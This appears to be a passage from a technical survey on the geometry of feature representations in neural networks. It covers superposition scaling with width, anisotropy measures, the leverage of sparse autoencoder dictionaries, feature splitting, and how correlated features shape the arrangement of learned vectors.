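Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, found that even in the toy model, the 1/d law holds only above a minimum width. They varied the width d while keeping 10,000 equally frequent features, with an average of k = 50 active at a time. In narrow networks, these identical features split into two groups, one with vectors of ordinary length and one with vectors close to zero. As the width grew, fewer features fell into the second group, until none did.

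The critical width is proportional to k ln(n/k), which is about 265 in this example, times a constant of order one. Below it, the loss comes mostly from unstored features and depends only weakly on width. Well above it, the loss is roughly proportional to

(k²/d) ln(n/k)

Guo and colleagues derived this by assuming that the stored vectors have the lowest mean squared overlap that the Welch bound allows. They note that this value approaches that of random vectors when features greatly outnumber dimensions, so the formula works for either arrangement. The loss depends on k differently than in the earlier study, where it grew in proportion to k, but those experiments had far fewer active features, at most about 7.5 on average.

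In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) separated the effects of width and depth on a language model's loss. They modelled the loss as the sum of a constant and three terms, which are inversely proportional to the cube root of training time, the width d, and the number of layers. The formula fitted both Pythia and Chinchilla models well, but Liu and Gore fixed the exponents in advance, and they call the Pythia evidence on width and depth less conclusive than the evidence on training time. They estimate that when a developer divides computing power optimally between model size and data, limited width accounts for a third of the loss that further scaling could remove.

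The exponent can also differ noticeably from 1 in toy models. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) reports an exponent of 1.30 ± 0.01 for networks with 32 to 512 dimensions, and describes this as roughly inverse scaling. Over that range, an exponent of 1.3 reduces the loss by a factor of 37, compared with 16 for a 1/d law.

### The narrow cone

Two papers from 2019 gave evidence that language models spread their vectors poorly. Jun Gao and colleagues reported that token vectors crowd into a narrow cone away from the origin. Kawin Ethayarajh found high average cosine similarity between hidden states, even for unrelated words. Researchers call this concentration in some directions anisotropy.

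The usual measure is the mean cosine between randomly chosen pairs of vectors. If we scale all vectors to unit length and pair each vector with itself as well as with the others, the mean cosine equals the squared length of the average vector. It therefore measures how strongly the vectors share one direction. But it can miss other kinds of concentration, because positive and negative cosines cancel.

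IsoScore, which William Rudman and colleagues introduced in 2022, measures how evenly the variance of a set of vectors is divided among the dimensions. Let λ₁, …, λ_d be the variances along the principal directions. The participation ratio

R = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

is the effective number of directions in use. It is d if all the variances are equal and 1 if a single direction has all the variance. The formula for IsoScore simplifies to

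(R − 1)/(d − 1)

so it ranges from 0 to 1. Variances describe deviations from the mean, so IsoScore cannot detect a direction that all vectors share.

An example in 4,096 dimensions shows how far the two measures can disagree. Suppose every coordinate varies independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The mean cosine is then 0 and the IsoScore is 1. If we add 640 to the first coordinate of every vector, the mean cosine rises to 0.99 but the IsoScore stays at 1. If we instead add 640 to that coordinate in half of the vectors and subtract it in the other half, the mean cosine stays at 0 but the IsoScore drops to almost 0.

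Real models also rank differently on the two measures. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) gives a mean cosine of 0.57 and an IsoScore of 0.002 for text embeddings from Qwen 2.5-7B. E5-large, a model trained to produce text embeddings, is more anisotropic than Qwen by mean cosine (0.70) but less anisotropic by IsoScore (0.118).

### Hidden states in recent models

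High cosines between hidden states persist in newer models. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports mean cosines above 0.90 between unrelated questions in several models of the Qwen family. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) studied 21 models on parallel sentences in ten languages. For six of these models, the table gives the mean cosine between random hidden states and the number of principal directions needed to hold 98% of the variance. Each model's values come from one middle or otherwise selected layer.

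| Model | Mean cosine | Directions for 98% of variance |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 0.86 | 20 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2 |

The hidden states of OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B both have 4,096 dimensions and a mean cosine of 0.99, but they vary in different ways. In OPT, the states share a large common component and vary around it in most directions. In Qwen3, two directions hold almost all the variance, so subtracting the mean would still leave the states concentrated near a plane.

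Most of the useful information lies outside those two directions. Holmström and colleagues found that the remaining directions, which have little variance, hold most of the information about which language a text is in. One measure of how much languages share a representation keeps only the directions that hold 98% of the variance, and it gave misleading results. It rated XGLM, a multilingual model, as low as the mostly English OPT, although XGLM was much better at transferring a skill learned in English to other languages.

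High cosine similarities between hidden states are weak evidence of how feature directions are spaced, because one strong feature present in every state is enough to make the similarities high.

### Why vectors share a direction

The optimiser is a well-tested cause of the apparent cone of token vectors. Daniel Biś and colleagues showed in 2021 that token vectors are spread almost evenly around their mean, so the cone comes mostly from a shift of the whole set away from the origin. They attributed the shift to the training updates. Each update moves the correct token's vector towards the current hidden state and all the others away from it. Most tokens are incorrect at most updates, so training pushes their vectors in similar directions.

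Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, point out that the updates to the token vectors should cancel in plain gradient descent. With learning rate η, the correct token's vector moves by η(1 − p)h, where p is its predicted probability, and every other token's vector moves by −ηqh, where q is that token's predicted probability. The probabilities sum to 1, so the updates sum to zero and the mean vector doesn't change.

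Adam, the optimiser that most language models use, breaks this balance. It divides each step by the square root of a running average of past squared gradients. For token vectors, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that this average is roughly proportional to how often the token occurs. If one token is 100 times rarer than another, Adam therefore multiplies the rarer token's steps by a factor about ten times larger. As a result, the steps no longer cancel and the mean of the token vectors drifts.

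They tested this explanation by giving all token vectors the same running average, a change they call Coupled Adam. In models with 125 to 760 million parameters, the mean vector was 63–82% as long as the average token vector with ordinary Adam, but 1–3% as long with Coupled Adam. The correlation between the vectors' cosines and human ratings of word similarity rose from at most 0.16 to at least 0.55. With the largest dataset, test loss also fell slightly, by 0.03 to 0.06. Because only the optimiser changed, this is strong evidence that Adam and unequal token frequencies cause the shift in token vectors.

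The causes of high cosines between hidden states are less clear. A few very large coordinates can be enough to produce them. If one coordinate is always 200 while the other 4,095 vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the mean cosine is 0.91. This doesn't explain why training produces such coordinates.

Self-attention is another proposed cause of anisotropy, but the evidence for a general effect is mixed. Ethayarajh found lower anisotropy in models whose attention runs in both directions than in those whose attention covers only earlier tokens. But *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports that allowing attention in both directions raised the average cosine at every layer of Sheared-Llama-1.3B.

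Very high cosines can occur without self-attention. Mamba, a language model architecture, has no attention and instead updates a running state as it reads. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports a mean cosine of 0.9999 between Mamba's final states for ten unrelated sentences. When the same model's outputs were averaged over each sentence, the mean cosine was only 0.453, so the result depends greatly on which vectors one measures.

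### Can both findings hold?

A set of vectors cannot have both a mean cosine of 0.99 and a mean squared cosine of 1/d, the value for random vectors in d dimensions, when d is large. The square of an average is never greater than the average of the squares, so the squared mean cosine is at most the mean squared cosine. If the mean squared cosine is 1/d and d is 4,096, the mean cosine is at most 1/64, or about 0.016. A mean cosine of 0.99 requires a mean squared cosine of at least 0.98, about 4,000 times the random value.

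The participation ratio gives an exact connection. For unit vectors, let λ₁, …, λ_d now be the eigenvalues of WWᵀ, without first subtracting the mean. By the same relations that give the Welch bound, the mean squared cosine, counting each vector's pairing with itself, is

Σ λᵢ² / (Σ λᵢ)² = 1/R

A value of 1/d means the vectors use all d directions evenly, with neither a large shared component nor a few dominant coordinates. Vectors with a mean cosine of 0.99 effectively use about one direction.

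Liu and colleagues measured output vectors, while Holmström and colleagues measured hidden states, which resolves much of the conflict. But some output vectors are anisotropic too, and Liu and colleagues do not describe subtracting the mean before computing overlaps.

Guha's measurements of token vectors in 45 models provide a check on this. For each model, Guha reports μ + 2σ, where μ is the mean cosine and σ is the standard deviation. The mean squared cosine is μ² + σ², which is at least (μ + 2σ)²/5. The table gives this lower limit for three of the Qwen2.5 models that Liu and colleagues also studied. All three use one matrix for both input and output.

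| Model | d | Mean squared overlap, at least | Multiple of 1/d, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 896 | 0.026 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1,536 | 0.014 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2,048 | 0.009 | 18 |

These token vectors overlap far more than random ones. The lower limits on their overlap still fall nearly in proportion to 1/d, so a rough 1/d trend does not rule out strong anisotropy. In the smallest model, the vectors effectively use at most 39 of the 896 dimensions.

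Guha divides the models into 14 with wide distributions of cosines and 31 whose token vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another. Most of the 14 use the same matrix for input and output. By the same calculation, the mean squared cosine is at least 1.5 times the random value even in every model of the second group. Most of these figures describe input vectors. Output vectors may be spread differently in models with separate matrices, because a token's input and output vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other in those models and the two sets have different distributions of cosines.

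Guha nevertheless concludes that training packs token vectors much better than chance, because random vectors could not keep their overlaps within the tolerance of 0.0645 estimated for the 32,000 tokens of Llama 2 7B. But that tolerance is the mean overlap plus two standard deviations (μ + 2σ), while the figure for random vectors is the largest overlap in the whole set. For random vectors in the same space, μ + 2σ is only about half of Llama's value. By this measure, Llama's input vectors are less well spread than random ones, which is unsurprising because related tokens such as "cat" and "cats" have similar vectors.

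### The effect of a shared mean on predictions

Large overlaps between output vectors do not necessarily cause interference. If every token vector contains the same component m, then for a given hidden state h, every token's score includes the same amount, ⟨m, h⟩. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so this amount cancels. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) therefore subtracts the mean from the output vectors after every training step, which leaves all predicted probabilities unchanged.

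Therefore, only the overlaps that remain after subtracting the mean matter for prediction. A 1/d law for these centred vectors would be more relevant to the loss than one for the raw rows. A component shared by all final hidden states also does not help distinguish contexts. Like a bias, it adds the same amount to a given token's score in every context, and it can make common tokens more likely in all of them.

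The shared mean can still disrupt training, because computers round large scores less precisely. Stollenwerk and colleagues trained models with 16 to 221 million parameters at seven learning rates and measured how much the loss rose, on average, above its value at the best rate. In models with separate input and output matrices, the average rise was 0.31 to 0.51 without correction. Subtracting the mean reduced it to between 0.03 and 0.06.

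## Feature directions found by sparse autoencoders

The features of a language model are unknown, so studies of their spacing rely on the dictionary vectors of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The spacing of these vectors is informative about the model only to the extent that it comes from the model rather than the SAE.

### Leverage

The best probe for a feature is sometimes a direction other than the feature's own. In the "cat" and "happy" example, using different probes removed the interference completely. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) therefore measures a dictionary by the interference that remains when every feature has its best linear probe.

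The best probe for feature i is the vector g that gives exactly 1 on wᵢ and responds as weakly as possible to all other directions. Finding it means minimising the sum of ⟨g, wⱼ⟩² over j ≠ i, subject to ⟨g, wᵢ⟩ = 1. With F = WWᵀ, as in the toy networks, the solution is

g = F⁻¹wᵢ / hᵢ, where hᵢ = wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ

The probe leaves a total squared interference of 1/hᵢ − 1, spread over the other features, where hᵢ is called the leverage of feature i. No interference remains when the leverage is 1, while a leverage of 1/16 leaves a total of 15.

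The same expression appeared earlier as the upper limit on a feature's capacity. The formula for a unit vector's capacity, 1/(1 + S), also gives its leverage if S is the smallest squared interference that any linear probe can achieve.

The n leverages always sum to d, so their average is d/n. The total interference, Σ 1/hᵢ − n, is lowest when they are all equal. It is then n(n − d)/d, the same total as in the Welch bound. Borobia and colleagues divide the actual total by this floor:

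R = (Σ 1/hᵢ − n) / (n(n − d)/d)

They also give the excess exactly. With c = d/n, the numerator exceeds the floor by

Σ (hᵢ − c)² / (c²hᵢ)

This is a weighted spread of the leverages, and it is zero only when they are all equal. Dividing by hᵢ gives the most weight to features with low leverage. The mathematics is classical, and signal processing uses the same optimisation to pick out one signal among several.

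For example, three features at 120 degrees in a plane each have a leverage of 2/3. The total interference is 1.5, which equals the floor, so R is 1. If two of the features instead point in opposite directions and the third is at right angles to them, the leverages are 1/2, 1/2 and 1. No linear probe can respond to one of the opposite features without responding to the other, so the total is 2 and R is 4/3. A ReLU decoder has much less interference between such a pair, so R applies only to linear readouts.

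### Why random vectors reach the floor

When n random vectors in d dimensions serve as their own probes, their interference is (n − 1)/(n − d) times the floor, or about twice the floor at two vectors per dimension. With the best probes, their interference is almost exactly at the floor for any number of vectors per dimension.

The difference arises because a random set covers some directions more densely than others. A probe along wᵢ picks up extra interference from the crowded directions. The factor F⁻¹ in the best probe corrects for this by reducing the probe's component along crowded directions and increasing it along less crowded ones. This is equivalent to first stretching the space until the vectors cover every direction equally, which turns any spanning set into a tight frame. After the stretching, each vector's squared length is its leverage, and R stays above 1 only because these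 lengths differ.

In a random set, these differences are tiny, because each leverage depends on all d coordinates of a vector and the fluctuations average out. For large sets of random unit vectors, R is about 1 + 2/n. For 4,084 vectors in 768 dimensions, this gives 1.0005, the value Borobia and colleagues measured.

A ratio near 1 therefore does not show that training has arranged the vectors well, or even that they are far apart. Stacked copies of one orthonormal basis have a ratio of exactly 1, as Borobia and colleagues point out. Vectors in a narrow cone can also have a ratio near 1. If every vector is the sum of the same large component and a random part, so that each pair overlaps by about 0.9, the leverages are still nearly equal because the best probes are almost at right angles to the shared component. R measures how evenly the vectors share the space once linear probes have adapted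 to them, so the raw overlaps need a separate check.

### Forty matrices from trained models

Borobia and colleagues calculated R for 40 published matrices after scaling every column to unit length. Twenty-four were SAE dictionaries for language models. The other 16 were weight matrices from LFM2.5-350M, a model that combines convolution and attention. Each column of these weight matrices is the vector that one neuron adds to the residual stream. They compared the 40 matrices with random matrices of the same shapes.

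They also used ten dictionaries from the research group EleutherAI, which had trained SAEs with the same method and data on two versions of the small language model SmolLM2-135M. One version was trained and the other still had random weights. The table shows the results for the SAEs and the controls. Unevenness is the standard deviation of the leverages divided by their mean.

| Vectors | Number of matrices | Vectors per dimension | R | Unevenness |
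|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs for Qwen models | 11 | 16 | 1.006–1.202 | 0.10–0.36 |
| SAEs for Pythia-160m | 3 | 5–85 | 1.067–1.075 | 0.28–0.47 |
| SAEs for SmolLM2, trained | 10 | 64 | 1.011–1.135 | 0.18–0.40 |
| SAEs for SmolLM2, random weights | 10 | 64 | 1.004–1.007 | 0.06–0.08 |
| Random vectors | 7 | 4.5–85 | 1.0000–1.0005 | 0.005–0.020 |

All 40 matrices from trained models were above their random controls, with ratios from 1.0055 to 1.2018, so even with the best linear probes, these vectors interfere more than random ones. The effect is modest even at the highest ratio, for layer 17 of Qwen3-8B, where the typical interference between two features is 0.0166, compared with 0.0151 for random vectors.

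The ratio depended more on the layer than on the size of the dictionary. In Qwen3-8B it fell from 1.20 at layer 17 to 1.02 at layer 30, and in SmolLM2 it was above 1.1 only at layers 15 and 18. The models shared no common pattern. For Pythia, a dictionary 16 times larger had almost the same ratio, although its leverages were much more uneven.

The ratio R and the unevenness can diverge like this because they depend on different aspects of how leverage is distributed. Suppose that n is much larger than d, and that 1% of the vectors have six times the average leverage while the others share the rest equally. The unevenness is then 0.50 and R is 1.04. If the 1% instead have one sixth of the average, the unevenness is only 0.08, but R is still 1.04. In the larger Pythia dictionaries, the additional unevenness seems to come mostly from vectors with unusually high leverage, which hardly affect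 R.

The SmolLM2 comparison is the best evidence on where the excess comes from. The dictionaries for the random-weight model had lower ratios than those for the trained model at all ten layers, so most of the excess depends on what the model learned. Fitting an SAE also contributes some, because the random-weight model's dictionaries were still about ten times as uneven as random vectors. Their excess at layer 3 was 0.0045, more than two fifths of the trained model's 0.0105, but at layer 18 it was only about a twentieth of the trained model's.

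The neuron vectors of LFM2.5 also had ratios above the random baseline, with a minimum of 1.008. These vectors don't come from an SAE, so SAE training cannot be the only source of uneven leverage. However, neurons are not features, and one neuron may contribute to several features.

### A guarantee of failure

Low leverage also limits how many features can be active before a linear probe with a threshold fails. If wᵢ has low leverage, the other vectors can reproduce it as a weighted sum with small weights. There is then a set of inputs with feature i and a set without it such that a weighted average of the activations in the first set equals a weighted average of those in the second. Because the probe is linear, its outputs on the two sets have equal averages under the same weights, so they can't all be above the threshold for the first set and below it for the second.

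Borobia and colleagues prove that this happens for a feature with leverage h, if h is at most 1/2, once the number of active features k reaches

1 + √((n − 1)h/(1 − h))

For a feature of average leverage in a large dictionary, this limit is slightly more than √d. Across the 40 matrices, the limit for the feature with the lowest leverage ranged from 13 to 45 active features. In every matrix, it was lower than in the random control, by 4 to 40 active features.

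These limits apply to the worst case among all possible combinations of active features, and real inputs may never contain the combinations that cause failure. The SAEs in the study use 50 or 64 vectors at a time, and at that number the formula predicts failure for nearly every feature of a random dictionary too. Borobia and colleagues did not test whether the earlier limits make SAEs less useful in practice.

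The study has other limits. Many SAEs contain dead latents, which are dictionary vectors that the encoder never uses, and large dictionaries are the most likely to contain them. Removing dead latents would not change any reconstruction, but it would change the leverage of the remaining vectors. The study did not use the activation data needed to identify dead latents. Its comparison with a random-weight model uses only one pair of models. The paper is a preprint, and its second version corrects three mathematical statements and withdraws several interpretations of its experiments on small networks, though none of the withdrawn claims concerned the 40 matrices.

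### Squared and fourth-power loss

Borobia and colleagues also trained 400 small networks to test which training choices make leverage uneven, because the published dictionaries cannot show this. Each network had d hidden neurons and n inputs, with n usually equal to 2d. The inputs were rarely active, and the networks were trained to return each positive input unchanged and replace each negative one with zero. The input weights gave the feature directions. Some networks minimised the usual squared error and others the fourth power of the error.

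The table compares both with untrained random vectors at two features per dimension. The last three columns give a limit for the worst feature. A linear probe with a threshold can detect every feature if the number of active features is below this limit.

| d | R, squared | R, fourth power | R, random | Limit, squared | Limit, fourth power | Limit, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18.6 | 1.0006 | 1.019 | 1.00 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
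| 100 | 25.0 | 1.0003 | 1.010 | 1.00 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| 200 | 29.9 | 1.0002 | 1.005 | 1.01 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| 400 | 32.3 | 1.0001 | 1.003 | 1.07 | 10.5 | 8.9 |

With squared loss, leverages at d = 50 ranged from 0.009 to 0.994, so some features had almost a whole dimension each and others had almost none. With fourth-power loss, they all lay between 0.48 and 0.52. This is probably because the fourth power penalises large errors more heavily. One error of 0.5 adds the same loss as 25 errors of 0.1 when errors are squared, and the same as 625 when they are raised to the fourth power. Ignoring a feature causes a few large errors, whereas interference spreads small errors over many features.

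The ratios for squared loss are not comparable with those of the SAE dictionaries, whose vectors all had length 1. Borobia and colleagues attribute the squared-loss ratios to vectors of very unequal length. These ratios show that the network represented some features weakly, not that it spaced their directions badly.

The random vectors and the networks trained on the fourth power both had ratios near 1, but the trained networks could handle one or two more active features. R does not capture this advantage. The advantage did not keep growing with width: it was 1.8 at 200 dimensions and 1.6 at 400. All these networks were trained for the same number of steps, so the widest ones may have been undertrained.

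Borobia and colleagues also optimised sets of vectors without any task. Gradient descent found a tight frame in every run when it minimised total squared overlap, but when it minimised the largest overlap, it only reduced that overlap to about three times the Welch bound. There may be no equiangular tight frame at the sizes they tried, so part of that gap may be unavoidable.

### The dictionary of a vision model

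Raw overlaps between dictionary vectors include the crowding that linear probes can correct for. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured these overlaps for DINOv2, a vision model trained on unlabeled images. The model divides each image into patches and represents each patch as a vector of 768 dimensions. The SAE had 32,000 dictionary vectors and explained more than 88% of the variance in the activations using eight at a time.

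Fel and colleagues compared the dictionary with random vectors and with an approximate Grassmannian frame. A Grassmannian frame is a set of vectors whose largest absolute overlap is as small as possible. At this load, the mean squared overlap of random vectors is within 2.5% of the lowest possible value, so the two reference sets differ mainly in their largest overlaps.

The dictionary started from random values, and training moved it away from the optimum. Most pairs still had small overlaps, but large overlaps were more common than among random vectors, and some vectors formed tight clusters. Some pairs were almost exactly opposite (overlap near −1), whereas the largest absolute overlap among 32,000 random directions in 768 dimensions is typically about 0.22. The vectors also covered the space unevenly. The dictionary's singular values, which show how much of the vectors' total squared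 length lies along each principal direction, fell off faster than for random vectors or the optimum.

The opposite pairs seem to have a different origin from those in toy networks, where the paired features are unrelated. In DINOv2, many opposite vectors stood for contrasting properties, such as white and black shirts or vertical and horizontal lines. Fel and colleagues interpret such a pair as the two ends of one axis, so these pairs do not show that the model packs unrelated features together.

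Related vectors also tended to be close together. For each of three tasks (classifying images, outlining objects and estimating depth), Fel and colleagues picked the 100 most important dictionary vectors. These overlapped more with one another than randomly chosen vectors did. The most important vectors for outlining objects, for example, all detected edges and borders. The overlap between two vectors was only weakly correlated with how often they were active together (0.28). Fel and colleagues suggest that some of this correlation would appear with any method that reconstructs activations as weighted sums.

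The type of SAE probably affected these measurements. Because ordinary SAEs find different features in different runs, Fel and colleagues required every dictionary vector to be a weighted average of real activations. This makes the result more reproducible but restricts where the vectors can go. If the activations vary mostly along certain directions, their averages will tend to do so too. Fel and colleagues mention that coverage may also be uneven because an SAE reduces its error most by placing more vectors where the activations vary most. The dictionary's distance from an optimal packing may therefore reflect the distribution of the activations more than the spacing of the model's features.

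### Landmarks instead of directions

Fel and colleagues think their results suggest that DINOv2 does not store concepts as nearly perpendicular directions. They propose the Minkowski representation hypothesis, under which an activation is a sum of a few parts, and each part is a weighted average of landmark points. For example, the activation for an image patch showing a brown rabbit might be the sum of a point near the "rabbit" landmark among animals and a point near the "brown" landmark among colours. The weights within each part are non-negative and sum to 1, so each part stays within the region its landmarks enclose.

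Attention naturally produces this structure. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of its value vectors, and the layer adds these outputs together. The hypothesis is named after the Minkowski sum, which is the set of all sums formed by taking one point from each of several regions.

The evidence is preliminary. Straight lines between two patch vectors soon left the region where real activations lie, while paths through neighbouring activations stayed close to it. A method that describes every patch of an image as a weighted average of only ten landmarks reconstructed the patches as well as the SAE did. Fel and colleagues say these results are compatible with the hypothesis, but that other mechanisms could also produce them.

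If the hypothesis is right, angles between landmarks are a poor measure of spacing. If two groups of landmarks contribute to every activation, adding a vector to every landmark in one group and subtracting it from every landmark in the other leaves the activations unchanged but changes the angles. For example, two landmarks in the same group at (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but adding (1, 1) to both moves them to (2, 1) and (1, 2), which have a cosine similarity of 0.8. The distance between them stays the same, so distances within a group would be a better measure.

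### Splitting one feature into many vectors

SAEs can also divide one feature among several closely spaced vectors, which researchers call feature splitting. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) shows why this happens when a feature needs more than one dimension, such as the day of the week.

Suppose that a feature's values lie on a circle of radius 1, and the SAE can use only one vector for it on each input. For the error to stay below 0.1, each vector can cover only the points within 5.7 degrees of it. The dictionary then needs 32 vectors to cover the circle, and neighbouring vectors overlap by 0.98. Keeping the error below 0.01 requires 315 vectors. If the SAE could use two vectors at once, four vectors pointing both ways along two perpendicular axes would be enough for any accuracy.

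Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version of this result. If a feature spans m dimensions and the SAE can use at most r vectors for it at once, with r less than m, the number of vectors needed for an error ε grows at least in proportion to

(1/ε)^((m−r)/r)

If a feature is three-dimensional and only one vector is used at a time, reducing the error by a factor of ten takes about a hundred times as many vectors.

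A penalty on the size of the coefficients encourages splitting even when the SAE can use enough vectors at once. With two perpendicular vectors, a point halfway between them on the circle has coefficients of 0.71 and 0.71, which sum to 1.41. A third vector pointing straight at it needs a coefficient of only 1. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding such a vector lowers the training loss if the penalty is not too large. This result does not cover SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest coefficients instead of penalizing their size.

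Mistral 7B represents the months in a circle, but an SAE for this model spread them over many vectors. Among 77 dictionary vectors selected for their response to month names, the 12 that contributed most to the representation of months accounted for only 28% of the total activation. Dalili and Mahdavi trained an SAE that assigns a small subspace to each feature instead of a single vector. One of its subspaces contained the whole circle, with the months in calendar order. In comparisons on GPT-2, however, this type of SAE reconstructed the activations less accurately than an ordinary one of the same size.

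The SAE's settings can therefore produce overlaps near 1 between vectors in a dictionary. In the circle example, the angle between neighbouring vectors depends on the allowed error and the number of vectors available, while the model's own circle stays the same.

Leverage largely fails to detect splitting. If 32 vectors are spread evenly around a circle that no other feature overlaps with, each has a leverage of 2/32, or 1/16. That is the average in a dictionary with 16 vectors per dimension, so this splitting does not raise R. A feature has low leverage when the SAE places more vectors per dimension in its part of the space than elsewhere. The excess that Borobia and colleagues found could therefore mean that SAEs divide some parts of the space more finely than others, and that they do this more for a trained model than for a random one. It doesn't necessarily mean that the model's own features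 are poorly spread.

### Random starts and random dictionaries

The exact positions of the vectors also depend on the SAE's random starting point, although in GPT-2 the vectors that changed between runs spanned much the same subspace each time. Leverage depends on how many vectors occupy each part of the space, so it may vary less between runs than the vectors themselves. Nobody seems to have tested this, and Borobia and colleagues measured only one dictionary for each combination of model, layer and size.

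A well-spread dictionary may have learned very little. In experiments by Korznikov and colleagues (2026), which Shi and colleagues cite, SAEs scored well even though their vectors had barely moved from their random start. Because these vectors are nearly random, their R should be close to 1. That would make them better spaced than any of the 40 matrices from trained models, even though their positions contain almost no information about the model's features.

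## Correlated features and the shapes they form

Packing theory treats all points alike. Swapping two points leaves the set of distances unchanged, so the theory predicts how far apart feature directions should be but not which features should be neighbours. This is adequate for independent features, which most of the toy networks above used. But in real data, features occur together. For example, a text that mentions Christmas is more likely than most to mention December. The error an overlap causes depends on how often the two features are active on the same input.

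### When overlap helps

Suppose two features share one dimension, as in the first example of superposition, but need not be independent. Each is present with probability p, and both are present with probability q. A feature has the value 1 when present. If the two features point in opposite directions and are read out with a ReLU, the readout fails only when both are present, so the expected squared error is 2q.

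The alternative is to give both features the same direction, with length 1/√2. The network then returns the average of the two values for each feature. This is correct when both are present or both are absent. When only one is present, the network returns 1/2 for each, so the total squared error is 1/2. That happens with probability 2(p − q), so the expected error is p − q.

The shared direction therefore has the lower error when q is greater than p/3, that is, when each feature is present on more than a third of the inputs that contain the other. It is nevertheless the worst possible packing, because the overlap is 1. If the features are independent, q is p², so the opposite pair has the lower error whenever p is below 1/3.

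Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, study the general case with the same kind of ReLU network that Elhage and colleagues used. They split the reconstruction of feature i into two parts:

x′ᵢ = ReLU(|wᵢ|²xᵢ + Σ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩xⱼ + bᵢ), with the sum over j ≠ i

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. If the interference is unrelated to xᵢ, it is noise that the network has to filter out with the ReLU and a negative bias. But if the interference rises and falls with xᵢ, it can supply part of the correct value. In the example with a shared direction, |wᵢ|² is 1/2, so a feature's own signal supplies half of its value. When both features are present, interference from the other supplies the rest.

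For a network without a ReLU, the best solution is known exactly. Once the mean is subtracted, WᵀW projects the data onto their d principal directions, the directions in which they vary most. If the data vary in at most d directions, the reconstruction is perfect, so the interference on feature i must equal (1 − |wᵢ|²)xᵢ, the part of xᵢ missing from the signal |wᵢ|²xᵢ. Prieto and colleagues call such interference constructive.

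Real text varies in more directions than a narrow network has dimensions, so some error remains. When one feature is present, the network may also partly reconstruct related features that are absent. A ReLU with a negative bias can suppress these false positives, so the same network can use helpful interference and filter out harmful interference.

Shi and colleagues point out that features often active together may need separate directions rather than overlapping ones, depending on the data and the training objective. If two features share a direction, for example, no decoder can tell which one is present when only one is.

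### The cost in weights

The two approaches also need different total squared weights. To filter interference and still reproduce each feature at full strength, the network needs feature vectors of length about 1, so their squared lengths sum to about n. In a projection onto d directions, the squared lengths sum to d, because their sum is the trace of WᵀW, which has d eigenvalues equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0.

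The totals are 2 and 1 in the two-feature example, and about 10,000 and 1,000 with 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions. In the larger case, the average squared length in the projection is 0.1, so a typical feature's own signal supplies only a tenth of its value and the rest has to come from other features.

Weight decay penalises squared weights, so it favours the projection, especially when features greatly outnumber dimensions. The lower penalty is worthwhile only if the features are correlated strongly enough for the projection to lose little information.

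The difference between independent and correlated features also helps explain why weight decay made networks drop rare features in the scaling experiments of Liu, Liu and Gore. If features are independent, the main directions of the data are the features that vary most, so projecting onto them drops the others. If features are correlated, a projection can keep part of every feature.

### From a circle to opposite pairs

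Prieto and colleagues tested these ideas on 12 artificial features that stand for the months. Each sample has a randomly chosen time of year, and a month's feature is more likely to be active the closer that month is to the chosen time. With the default settings, the chosen month is active about 95% of the time, a month two steps away 62%, and the opposite month 0.1%. The researchers trained networks with 2 to 12 dimensions, with and without a ReLU.

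With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the month features in a circle set by the data's main directions, much as the linear network did. Neighbouring months had positive overlaps and helped to reconstruct one another. With six to ten dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the features in opposite pairs, as toy networks do with independent features, while the linear network kept the circle. With 12 dimensions, every feature had its own axis, and the circle was no longer visible in the weights, though it remained in the data.

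The switch happens at the width where packing theory would allow it. Twelve vectors can avoid positive overlaps only in at least six dimensions, and in six they form a cross polytope. But packing theory does not determine which features are paired, and there are 10,395 ways to divide 12 features into pairs. Pairing months half a year apart would cause almost no errors, because they are hardly ever active together, while pairing neighbours would cause errors on many samples.

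The same thing happened when Prieto and colleagues replaced the circle of correlations with a figure of eight or a sphere. The overlaps in the two kinds of network were similar at two and three dimensions but diverged at higher widths.

### Ten thousand words

For a more realistic test, Prieto and colleagues used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They kept the 10,000 most frequent words after removing common ones such as prepositions. Each input covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and records only which of these words appear (a "bag of words"). They used about 1.6 million inputs for training and 180,000 for validation. Each word is a feature, so the true features are known, as in a toy network, but their correlations come from real text.

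At a width of 200, the word directions formed clusters of related words, such as verbs, proper names and sports. Among the scientific words, those for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology formed separate clusters. The clusters weakened at a width of 800 but returned when the network was trained with weight decay, as expected from the argument about weight penalties. The evidence for this is mostly visual and comes from UMAP, a method that draws high-dimensional points in a plane while keeping neighbours together as far as possible. Plots made with two other methods also showed clusters.

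A network can place a feature near related ones without storing it accurately. Even words for which the network explained less than 30% of the variance clustered with related words, although the network had not stored enough information to tell them apart reliably.

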